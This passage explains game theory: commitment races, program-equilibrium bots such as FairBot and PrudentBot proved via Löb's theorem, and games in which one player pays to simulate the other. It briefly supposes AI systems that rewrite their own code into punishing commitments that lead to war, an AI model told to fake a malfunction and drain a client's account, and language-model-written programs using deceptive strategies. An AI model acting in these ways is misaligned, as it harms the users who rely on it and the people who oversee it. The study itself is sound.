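If the other player looks first with probability *q*, committing is worth 9*q* and looking is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), so committing is better when *q* is above 1/5. The payoffs are ordered as in Chicken, so trying to win the bargaining game by committing early leads to another game of the same kind, one step earlier. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player commits four times out of five. Both then demand 9 and get nothing 64% of the time, and each averages $1.80.

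The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gave this problem its usual name in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He describes it for "consequentialists", meaning agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, even if someone deliberately arranged a bad choice for them. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others have set up. Among them, whoever commits first can largely control the rest. As in Wei Dai's logical order, what counts as first depends on what agents know rather than on clock time, because each agent adapts its choices to the commitments it has already learned about.

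The disaster comes when two agents commit without knowing about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One system counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its threshold. Both are standard formulas for a fair division. Years later the two systems meet and end up at war.

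Such formulas can conflict. For example, two players may divide $10 as they like, but the second has no use for more than $6. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two gains and gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain, which is $10 for the first and $6 for the second, so they get $6.25 and $3.75. If each commits to the formula that favors it, their demands total $11.25, which is more than the $10 available, and neither gets anything, even though each demand was fair by that player's own standard.

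Kokotajlo expected readers to object that no intelligent agent would make such a foolish commitment. He replied that agents have a reason to think longer, but also a competing reason to commit while others can still learn of the commitment and adjust to it. The second reason pushes them to commit earlier than is good for them as a group, when they know less than they eventually will. He answered the objection that people seldom ruin each other this way by saying that a person can't become committed for life just by deciding to, whereas an AI system could do so by changing its code. He was not certain that the problem would be serious.

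### Refusing to give in

The philosopher Derek Parfit had described both the tactic and a defence in 1984. He imagined people who can read each other's dispositions and never knowingly make themselves worse off. One of them becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats, and threatens not to cooperate without the largest share. The others hand it over. Parfit's defence is to become a "threat-ignorer", whom nobody would bother to threaten. But he thought it irrational to ignore a threat that someone has already made and will carry out. An agent that has just computed that the other player will demand $9 is in that position, since it can have a dollar or nothing.

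Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races arise only among agents who act like idiots when they meet an opponent that seems committed. Suppose he considers an even split of $10 fair and someone demands $6. He agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand earns slightly less on average than the $5 a fair request would have earned, however early the other player committed to it.

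In the number-writing game, an agent using this method would answer a 9 by writing 1 with a probability slightly below 5/9, and 5 the rest of the time. Demanding 9 would then earn a human slightly less than $5 on average, so a human who knew about the method would ask for 5. Against a human who demands 9 regardless, the agent still averages about 56 cents, compared with $1 for always giving in. To do better than always giving in, it has to deter about one opponent in ten, while an agent that always writes 5 has to deter about one in five.

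Kokotajlo agreed with Yudkowsky about how a rational agent should behave, and said this was why he had restricted the problem to consequentialists in his narrow sense, which excludes agents that turn down money because of how the demand arose. He worried that people might build narrow consequentialists anyway, because the existing theories of rationality that experts would use are of that type.

Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and didn't know how to turn what Yudkowsky would do in one particular game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky granted that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve. He had meant to describe properties a solution should have, without claiming to know how to derive one.

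One difficulty is that his method needs a standard of fairness. In the number-writing game $5 is an obvious standard, but in the game with the $6 limit the two players could disagree in good faith. If the first demands $6.25 and the second thinks $5 is fair, the second accepts with a probability just below 5/6.25, or 80%, so the deal fails about one time in five rather than every time. Another participant objected that an opponent could use the same method in reverse, with equally good reason, to penalize anyone who holds to a different standard of fairness. Yudkowsky expected sufficiently smart agents not to reward such attempts to outdo one another. The participant agreed that they could behave this way, but asked why most of them would, since they might start with very different beliefs about their opponents.

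Other replies recommend not looking at all. One commenter noted that a commitment is useless unless the opponent learns of it, so a driver in Chicken can defeat the steering-wheel trick by wearing a blindfold. Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is much like making a commitment, since it means acting on one's own guesses, and two blindfolded drivers who guess wrong still crash. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued similarly that a superintelligent AI could resist the pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other party. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and defended only the narrower claim that the proposed scheme could keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating to disaster. Not looking protects a player from having to settle for $1, but it doesn't make two independent demands add up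 to $10.

Kokotajlo has since become more hopeful, because the success of bullying depends on how many opponents resist it. If a share *r* of opponents always write 5 and the rest give in, demanding 9 earns an average of 9(1 − *r*) dollars, which is less than the $5 from a fair demand once *r* exceeds 4/9. He argued that evolved or trained agents will often have acquired some resistance to exploitation before they learn any game theory. A critic replied that the exploiters may be just as stubborn, since they too can reason that compromise would weaken their bargaining position and commit to rejecting an even split. An agent that never gives in to such opponents can't be exploited by them, but it may still get nothing.

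## Programs that cooperate by proof or by simulation

In Wei Dai's one-shot game, a player's ability to compute its opponent's move prevents mutual cooperation. But players can also use that ability to cooperate with opponents they have never met, as in program games, where two people each submit a program and each program reads the other's code before choosing a move. The programs below play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, with the usual payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0.

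### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 independently proposed a program that compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz reached the same solution in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs such that neither author could gain by submitting a different one. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call the program CliqueBot in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Two copies of CliqueBot get 3 each. CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then gets at most 1, so the two copies are an equilibrium.

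CliqueBot needs almost no computing power, but one extra space in the opponent's code makes it defect. It also defects against a program that reads "if the two programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", although that rule means the same as its own. Howard wrote his version in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the notation of mathematical logic, so the two would have defected against each other. To get cooperation, the programmers have to agree on an exact text beforehand, or at least anticipate each other's programs well enough to list them as acceptable.

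Comparing code can also support outcomes much less fair than 3 each. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can yield any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold them to, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *49* (Filan, 2026), a podcast episode on program equilibrium, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates while the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the usual payoffs, they average 1.8 and 3.8. The first player accepts this because any other program would meet constant defection and earn at most 1. Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, so letting programs read each other allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

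### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A program with more computing power can examine what its opponent will do rather than how the opponent's code is written. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) developed one such program, FairBot, from unpublished work by Slepnev. FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

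Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this result is harder to see. Each cooperates only after proving that the other cooperates, so one might expect both to find no proof and defect. Andrew Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. According to his paper *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

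The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement P, if PA proves "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA proves P. This is surprising because the quoted statement seems to make only the modest claim that PA does not prove P if P is false. Yet PA can prove this claim only when it can also prove P itself.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which Gödel showed how to build in arithmetic. Let L be the sentence "if PA proves L, then P".

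1. Suppose PA proves L. Then PA proves "if PA proves L, then P", because that is what L says.
2. PA can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Putting these together, PA proves P.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if PA proves L, then PA proves P".
4. By assumption, PA proves "if PA proves P, then P". It therefore proves "if PA proves L, then P".
5. That sentence is L. So PA has proved L, and by step 2 it proves P.

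For two FairBots, let P be "both programs cooperate". If PA proves P, then each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. PA can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves P, and the programs find the proof and cooperate.

The argument depends only on how each program responds to a proof. It still works if the programs are written in different languages, and in many cases if they use different axioms. An even simpler program looks for a proof that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will too. Against an exact copy the proof is trivial, because both halves of the statement are the same. If the copy has extra spaces or a rearranged condition, the proof is only slightly longer. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that this program also cooperates with FairBot.

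The outcome depends heavily on what the programs try to prove. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it sounds friendlier than FairBot. The proof is the same as for two FairBots, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged.

Nobody knew what FairBot does against this trusting program until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) worked it out with a symmetry argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into the trusting program and vice versa. So when both programs have the same limit on proof length, they must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and gets 5, while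 the trusting program cooperates and gets 0.

### Proofs of limited length

A program that searches all possible proofs will never stop if no proof exists. Critch therefore studied a FairBot that considers only proofs of at most *k* characters. When two of these programs play each other and *k* is too small for the proof they need, both defect and get 1 each. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It implies that for every *k* above some threshold, both programs find the proof, cooperate and get 3 each.

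The proof describes searches of length *k* without carrying them out, so its length grows much more slowly than *k*, and it fits within the limit once *k* is large enough. The ZFC proofs in the formal versions of "agent simulates predictor" are short for the same reason.

A small limit on proof length causes failures even against very simple opponents. Critch and colleagues consider the trusting program with a limit of ten characters, playing against a program that always defects. Ten characters are too few to prove that the opponent defects, so the trusting program cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects. If FairBot's limit is too small, it makes the safer mistake of defecting, even against a program that always cooperates.

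These results establish what the programs would do, but the programs can be impractical to run. The simplest search tries every string of up to *k* characters, and an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 100^*k* strings of length *k* alone. Critch and colleagues expect their results to carry over to practical theorem provers, which search more selectively. Duclaux and colleagues determined the moves by reasoning about the programs instead of running them. They also used a theorem in place of Critch's assumption about how efficiently a proof system can verify its own proofs, and checked the whole argument in the proof checker Lean.

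### Two FairBots with different limits

The two players don't need equal computing power to cooperate. Critch proved that two FairBots cooperate whenever both their limits exceed a certain threshold, even if one limit is a million times the other. In the theorem, each search also gets a further allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code, because a proof about the opponent has to mention the opponent's limit, and a larger number takes more characters to write. Slepnev had earlier sketched a similar argument in *AI cooperation in practice* for two programs with different limits and proof systems, each looking for a proof that both make the same move.

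If one program's limit is too small, both programs defect. The weaker program cannot find a proof that the stronger one cooperates, so it defects. The stronger program then cannot prove that the weaker one cooperates, however long it searches, so it defects too.

| Limits | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **Both too small** | Neither finds a proof | 1, 1 |
| **One too small, the other large** | The weaker program finds no proof, and the stronger one has nothing true to find | 1, 1 |
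| **Both above the threshold** | Both find a proof | 3, 3 |

In the middle row, both players would gain if the weaker one got a better computer, but in the five-round game between finite automata, upgrading the weaker player to match the stronger one reduced both players' payoffs.

A FairBot whose proof-length limit is far larger than its opponent's is in the same position as the second player in Wei Dai's game. Its limit may be large enough for a proof that traces the weaker program's whole search and shows that the weaker program will cooperate. The stronger program could then earn 5 by defecting, but its code makes it cooperate, and the weaker program was able to prove this without tracing the stronger program's search.

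### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when it could have earned 5. LaVictoire and colleagues describe PrudentBot, which avoids this by cooperating only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows the payoffs with unlimited proof length, with the row program's payoff first.

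| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

PrudentBot looks for the proof about defection in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. Proving that FairBot defects against a constant defector requires showing that FairBot finds no proof that the defector cooperates. If PA contained a contradiction, it would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates. PA can't prove its own consistency, so a PrudentBot that used only PA for both proofs would fail to cooperate even with its own copy.

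LaVictoire and colleagues use the example of a person with a cold to answer the objection that it is wrong to exploit a program that always cooperates. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. This can look like a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by infecting friends. The example shows that a cooperative move alone doesn't create an obligation, though an opponent with interests that matter might be a different case.

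There is also a strategic reason to prefer PrudentBot over FairBot. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs spread if they earn more than average. In most runs, FairBot ended up coexisting with programs that always cooperate, because all of them earned the same. Defectors can easily exploit these unconditional cooperators, and FairBot does nothing to limit how many there are.

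No one yet knows whether PrudentBot works when both of its searches have the same limit *k*. It would have to prove, in at most *k* characters, that another program's search of length *k* fails, and that proof may need more than *k* characters. Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to the open question in logic of whether a system can prove, in about *n* characters, that none of its proofs of up to *n* characters leads to a contradiction. If such short proofs don't exist, this version of PrudentBot defects against both FairBot and its own copy. If the proof it needs does fit within *k*, it cooperates with both.

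### A simulation that always ends

A more direct approach than FairBot's is to run the opponent's program and copy its move. This works against a program that simply cooperates or defects, but two programs that use this approach would simulate each other forever.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by making the program cooperate outright with some small probability *e*. Otherwise, the program simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the result.

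Suppose two such programs play with *e* = 0.1. One of them cooperates at once with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulates the other, which does the same. This chain of runs ends at the *n*th run with probability 0.9^(*n*−1) × 0.1, so it contains 1/*e* = 10 runs on average. Only about one chain in 200 is longer than 50 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates at once, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and each gets 3.

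Oesterheld compares this to playing tit for tat in a repeated game. Each simulation takes the place of an earlier round, although the actual game has only one round.

The outright cooperation that ends the chain also gives defectors something to exploit. A program that always defects gets 5 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4*e*. This is less than the 3 it could get by cooperating if *e* is below 1/2. Oesterheld's program gets 1 − *e* against it. A faster computer allows a smaller *e*, which reduces this loss but makes the chains longer:

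| *e* | Average number of runs in a chain | What a constant defector earns | What Oesterheld's program earns against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| **0.1** | 10 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| **0.01** | 100 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

A program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. Suppose *e* is 0.4 and the opponent cooperates at random five times in six. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.9. The opponent averages 2.7 when it cooperates and 4.6 when it defects. Its overall average is about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. With these payoffs, every such mixture is unprofitable only if *e* is at most 1/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 for a game in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. In that game, defecting earns exactly 1 more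 than cooperating whatever the other player does, so mixing the two moves brings no further advantage.

### When one program proves and the other simulates

Oesterheld shows that FairBot and his simulating program cooperate with each other, again by Löb's theorem. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program cooperates with it. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so it cooperates if FairBot does. Therefore, if there is a proof that the simulating program cooperates with FairBot, it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

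PrudentBot needs an adjustment to cooperate with the simulating program. It can't prove that the simulating program always defects against a constant defector, because that program cooperates with probability *e*. PrudentBot therefore defects and averages 1 + 4*e*, while the simulating program averages 1 − *e*. If PrudentBot instead requires its opponent to defect against a constant defector with probability at least 1 − *e*, both programs cooperate.

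Whether proof or simulation takes less computing depends on the opponent. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, favor simulation because it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but running one is straightforward. Critch and colleagues argue that proofs can take less computing than mutual simulation if the search starts with statements that stop the programs from reasoning about each other in a loop. A player without enough computing power to finish simulating its opponent may also still be able to prove something about it.

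### Why these programs avoid the loss in ASP

The chooser in "agent simulates predictor" (ASP) works out the prediction, treats it as fixed, and takes the extra $1,000 whatever the prediction is. FairBot also works out what the other program will do, but it doesn't choose its reply by comparing payoffs. Its rule makes its move depend on the other program's move, as does the rule in Oesterheld's program. An opponent that analyzes either program finds that the program will cooperate if the opponent does.

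Critch considers the objection that FairBot misses an opportunity when it plays another FairBot. The two programs run on computers in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, so neither printout can affect the other. By causal reasoning, a FairBot that printed "defect" would therefore earn 5 instead of 3. Critch replies that no program can earn 5 against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent cooperates, and it could not have proved this about an opponent that was going to defect.

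The same approach solves a version of ASP. Suppose the chooser takes one box if it can prove that the predictor fills the opaque box, and otherwise takes both. Suppose the predictor fills the box if it can prove that the chooser takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty. Both are then following FairBot's rule, so if both can search far enough, Löb's theorem implies that the predictor fills the box and the chooser gets $1,000,000. This settles the outcome in the chooser's favor, which matching the prediction alone seemed to leave open.

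This doesn't repair the decision theory that failed in ASP. FairBot follows a fixed rule and never compares payoffs, so its author has to compare them beforehand. An author who follows causal decision theory has good reason to submit FairBot against another FairBot, because the choice of program affects what the opponent's program does. Drescher's chooser has to decide after finishing its calculation, with no author to fix its rule in advance.

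### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

With three or more players, Oesterheld's original program may never finish running. If it simulates each of two opponents with probability 1 − *e*, each run starts 2 − 2*e* new simulations on average, which is more than one when *e* is below 1/2. Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this problem but may not reveal whom to punish, because a player who defects in the simulation may only be punishing someone else.

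Cooper and colleagues designed programs that randomly choose a number of imaginary earlier rounds and simulate every player in them. The programs give each simulation a shortened list of random numbers so that it starts closer to the first round, which makes the process end with probability 1. The average running time is still infinite for small *e* if the programs repeat the same simulations, but it grows only as a power of 1/*e* if they store the results.

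If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit them to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, simulation cannot sustain all the payoffs that comparing code can.

In their example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. The other two simulate it using their own random numbers, so each sees a defection only three quarters of the time, independently of what the other sees and of what the pirate actually does. As a result, they often fail to hire the lawyer together, and the defecting pirate averages more than 10 even against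 the best punishment. They could coordinate if they shared random numbers.

None of this prevents cooperation in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where one player can punish a defector alone. But it means that extra computing power can't always replace something as simple as a shared coin.

### Partly hidden code and programs written by language models

All these programs need to see the opponent's code, and a large computer is of little use without it. Duclaux and colleagues tested what happens when each program gets only partial information about which of eight programs it is facing. A program cooperated if it was likely enough to be facing an opponent it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80% and the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium and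 every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when they could identify the opponent exactly.

With full information, all the simulated populations of these eight programs also ended in full cooperation. The result depends on which programs the researchers included. With a library of ten, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. The outcomes of some matches also depend on the unsolved question about proof length. When the researchers assumed the opposite answer for the original eight programs, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

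People who write programs for such games have often relied on cruder methods. Filan took part in a tournament with strict limits on program length and running time. Many programs there cooperated if the opponent's code contained a string that their programmers took as a sign of cooperation. This check takes almost no computing, but a program can contain the string and still defect.

Language models can now write the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well leading models predict what such programs will do, and had models write their own programs to play in pairs and in evolving populations. The resulting strategies included cooperative, payoff-maximizing and deceptive ones. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to interpret the opponent's program, because exact proofs are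 hard to obtain. This makes program games more practical, but it loses FairBot's guarantee that a defector can't fool it into cooperating. FairBot acts only on a valid proof, whereas a language model may misread a program written to deceive it.

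## Games in which one player can pay to simulate the other

In a program game, both programs can read each other's code for free. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other and has to pay to do it. That player must decide whether simulating is worth the cost, and the other player must guess whether it is being simulated.

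### How the model works

Any two-player game can be enlarged by giving one player, the simulator, the extra option of paying *c* to learn exactly which move the other player will make and then playing the best reply to it. The simulator gets the payoff from that reply minus *c*, and the simulated player gets their usual payoff from the same pair of moves. The simulated player chooses a move without knowing whether the simulator has paid to see it. The question is what Nash equilibria this enlarged game has.

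Because the simulator always plays the best reply, it can't commit to copying the other player's move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best reply to either move, so simulating wouldn't change what the simulator does. It therefore never simulates at any price above zero, and both players defect, as they would without the option to simulate. The model can't reproduce the loss in Wei Dai's one-shot game, which requires players who would otherwise have cooperated because they reason alike. In this model, simulation matters only in games where the simulator's best reply depends on what the other player does.

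### The trust game

Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If she accepts and Bobble cooperates, they make a profit of $50,000 and split it evenly. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first and a simulation price of 7, the game is:

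| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the bottom row, Alice walks out and both players get 0, because if she were at all likely to trust Bobble, Bobble would do better by defecting.

Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and see what it will do. If she did this every time, Bobble would always cooperate, because she would catch every attempt to cheat. But then she would already know the result, and could save the $7,000 by trusting Bobble blindly. If she always did that, Bobble would cheat. So in equilibrium Alice can neither always simulate nor always trust blindly.

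Alice can randomize between simulating Bobble and trusting it blindly. Cooperating earns Bobble 25 whether or not Alice simulates. Defecting earns it 150 if she trusts blindly and 0 if she simulates, so the two moves are equally good for Bobble when she trusts blindly one time in six. Simulating saves Alice 100 whenever Bobble was going to defect. If Bobble defects 7% of the time, simulating saves her 7 on average, which equals its price. In equilibrium, Alice simulates five times out of six and Bobble cooperates 93% of the time. Alice averages 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25, or $16,250, and Bobble averages $25,000.

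Simulation makes trust possible, but the equilibrium without trust still exists, and the players could stay stuck in it. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, Alice would gain at most 0.28 × 25 = 7 by finding the occasions when it cooperates, so the programmer isn't worth hiring and she walks out.

### What happens as the price falls

The same sums give the trusting equilibrium at other prices, again in thousands of dollars:

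| Price | Alice simulates | Bobble defects | Alice averages | Bobble averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 times in 6 | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| **7** | 5 times in 6 | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| **15** | 5 times in 6 | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| **20** | 5 times in 6 | 20% | 0 | 25 |

Alice simulates just as often when simulation gets cheaper, because how often she does so depends on how tempted Bobble is to cheat, and the price doesn't affect that temptation. A lower price makes Bobble cheat less, because a cheaper simulation is worth running even when cheating is rare. If the price is above 20, Alice would do better to walk out, and the trusting equilibrium disappears.

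If simulation is free, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble always cooperates and Alice trusts it whether or not she simulates it first. The equilibrium in which Bobble always defects and Alice always walks out also remains, because a simulation would only show her that Bobble defects. That equilibrium disappears only if someone pays Alice to simulate. She then simulates every time, so Bobble in effect moves first, as the simulated player did in Wei Dai's logical order of decisions. Bobble knows that she will trust it if it cooperates and leave if it defects, so it cooperates.

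That last case resembles Newcomb's problem, which Kovařík and colleagues regard as a variant of the trust game with simulation. Filling the opaque box corresponds to trusting, and taking only that box corresponds to cooperating. But Newcomb's predictor follows a fixed rule and always makes a prediction. A predictor with Alice's incentives would sometimes fill the box without making a prediction, and the chooser would sometimes take both boxes in the hope that it had done so.

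The pattern in the table holds for any game with finitely many moves: there is a finite list of prices at which the nature of the equilibria can change abruptly. Between neighbouring prices on the list, an equilibrium can continue with the simulator's strategy unchanged while the simulated player's probabilities change linearly with the price. The simulated player's payoff also stays the same, which is why Bobble gets 25 at every price in the table and Alice bears the whole cost. In one family of games with *n* moves per player, the list has at least 2^*n* prices.

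Kovařík and colleagues also prove that simulation helps in every game where trust is the only obstacle. In these games, both players would be better off than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could openly commit to a move. If the simulated player is also unaffected by how the simulator chooses between equally good replies, cheap enough simulation always adds an equilibrium that is better for both. For games in general, determining whether simulation helps is co-NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method for it and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

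### When the ability to simulate does harm

In zero-sum games, simulation can help only the simulator, much as extra memory never hurts a player in repeated games of that kind. In other games it can hurt the player who has it. Here the row player is the simulator:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does. The row player therefore chooses Down and gets 2, while the column player gets 1. If the row player always simulates, the column player knows that Left leads to Down and a payoff of 1, while Right leads to Up and a payoff of 2. The column player switches to Right, and the row player's payoff drops from 2 to 1.

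Being able to simulate the other player can leave a player worse off even when simulating is voluntary and costs money. At a price of 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which the row player simulates half the time and otherwise plays Up, while the column player chooses Right nine times in ten. The row player averages 0.9, and would still get at most 0.9 against this opponent if it stopped simulating. The original equilibrium, which gives the row player 2, still exists, but only if the column player expects the row player not to simulate.

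Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose Alice proposes that she and Bob start a business together. If he agrees, the business will earn them 100 each. Bob will put his share in a savings account protected by a four-letter password. Alice can leave the account alone or try to guess the password.

| Outcome | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob declines** | 0 | 0 |
| **They work together and Alice leaves the account alone** | 100 | 100 |
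| **Alice guesses correctly and takes the money** | 200 | −10 |
| **Alice guesses wrongly and goes to jail** | −999 | 123 |

(Bob's extra 23 when Alice goes to jail comes with a reference to research on *Schadenfreude*.)

There are 26^4 = 456,976 possible passwords. If Bob picks one at random, Alice has almost no chance of guessing it, so she leaves the account alone and both get 100. Now suppose Alice can pay to simulate Bob's choice of password. Stealing would earn her 100 more than honesty, so she will simulate whenever the price is below 100. Bob foresees this and declines, since 0 is better than −10. Both players lose the 100 they would have made.

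Both players end up worse off, whether or not they reason alike. Alice would like to promise not to look, but Bob has no reason to believe her, because once the money is in the account she would gain by breaking the promise. Before the business starts, she would pay up to 100 to lose the ability to look.

Cheap simulation helps in the trust game but does damage here, so a game that combines the two can turn out best when simulation has a moderate price. In Kovařík and colleagues' example, Alice first decides whether to deal with Bob. If she does, Bob chooses between the joint business and a guessing game. In the guessing game, Alice wins 150 if she simulates Bob and almost certainly loses 150 to him otherwise. Alice refuses to deal with Bob if she can't simulate him, because he would pick the guessing game. Free simulation would let her beat him at that game, but it would also let her steal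 his savings, so Bob would stay away.

At a price of 101, it is no longer worth it for Alice to simulate in order to steal, because stealing gains her only 100. Simulating is still worth the price in the guessing game, where it turns a loss of 150 into a win of 150. In equilibrium, Alice simulates about a quarter of the time and Bob picks the guessing game about once in 200. Alice averages nearly 100 and Bob about 75, whereas both would get 0 if simulation were free or unaffordable.

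### Learning the probabilities but not the move

Alice can steal the password only because the model lets her predict Bob's random choices. A real program might use random numbers that outsiders can't predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) compares simulating a player's actual move with simulating only the probabilities of each move. In this version, Bob sends a robot to play for him, and Alice can pay to analyse it.

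In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the robot picks each move with probability 1/3. If Alice can simulate its actual move, she wins every time. If she can learn only its probabilities, the simulation doesn't help her. But if Bob secretly chooses among three robots, one that always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, either kind of simulation reveals the move, because the randomness is in Bob's choice rather than in the robot.

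The distinction determines the outcome in a trust game with slightly different numbers. If Alice trusts the robot and it cooperates, she and Bob get 20 each. If it defects, she gets −100 and Bob gets 100. She can also walk out for 0, and simulation costs 2. If simulation reveals the actual move, the earlier reasoning still works. Alice simulates 80% of the time, Bob has the robot defect 2% of the time, and on average Alice gets 17.6 and Bob gets 20.

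Now suppose simulation reveals only the robot's probabilities. A robot that cooperates 99% of the time is better for Bob than one that always cooperates, since Alice would hardly walk out over a 1% risk. He can keep lowering the figure until Alice's expected payoff from trusting is zero, which happens at 100/120, or about 83.3%. The 2 she paid for the simulation doesn't affect her decision, because she has already spent it. A robot at that threshold earns Bob an average of 33.3 when Alice trusts it, compared with 20 for one that always cooperates.

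Alice can work this out too. Simulating costs 2 and will never reveal a robot that leaves her more than 0, so she doesn't simulate. As in the original game, Bob would defect if she trusted him blindly, so she walks out. Bob is like the human who demands $9 out of $10. He can leave a well-informed opponent with next to nothing, but because Alice has to pay to become informed, she stays uninformed and they both get nothing.

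### Partial trust and the robot that knows too much

Simulating probabilities can still help if Alice has an option between full trust and walking out. For example, she might register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks:

| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts fully** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice trusts partially** | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| **Alice declines to deal** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

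If the robot cooperates with probability *p*, full trust is better for Alice than partial trust when 10*p* > 75(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 75/85, or about 88.2%. If Bob sets *p* lower, Alice will switch to partial trust after simulating, and his payoff will fall from about 29 to about 12. He therefore chooses 88.2%, which gives Alice an average payoff of 5.9 and so a reason to deal with him.

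With a price of 2, there is an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and then either trusts fully or walks out. The rest of the time, she trusts partially without simulating. She averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2, compared with 0 each if she couldn't simulate.

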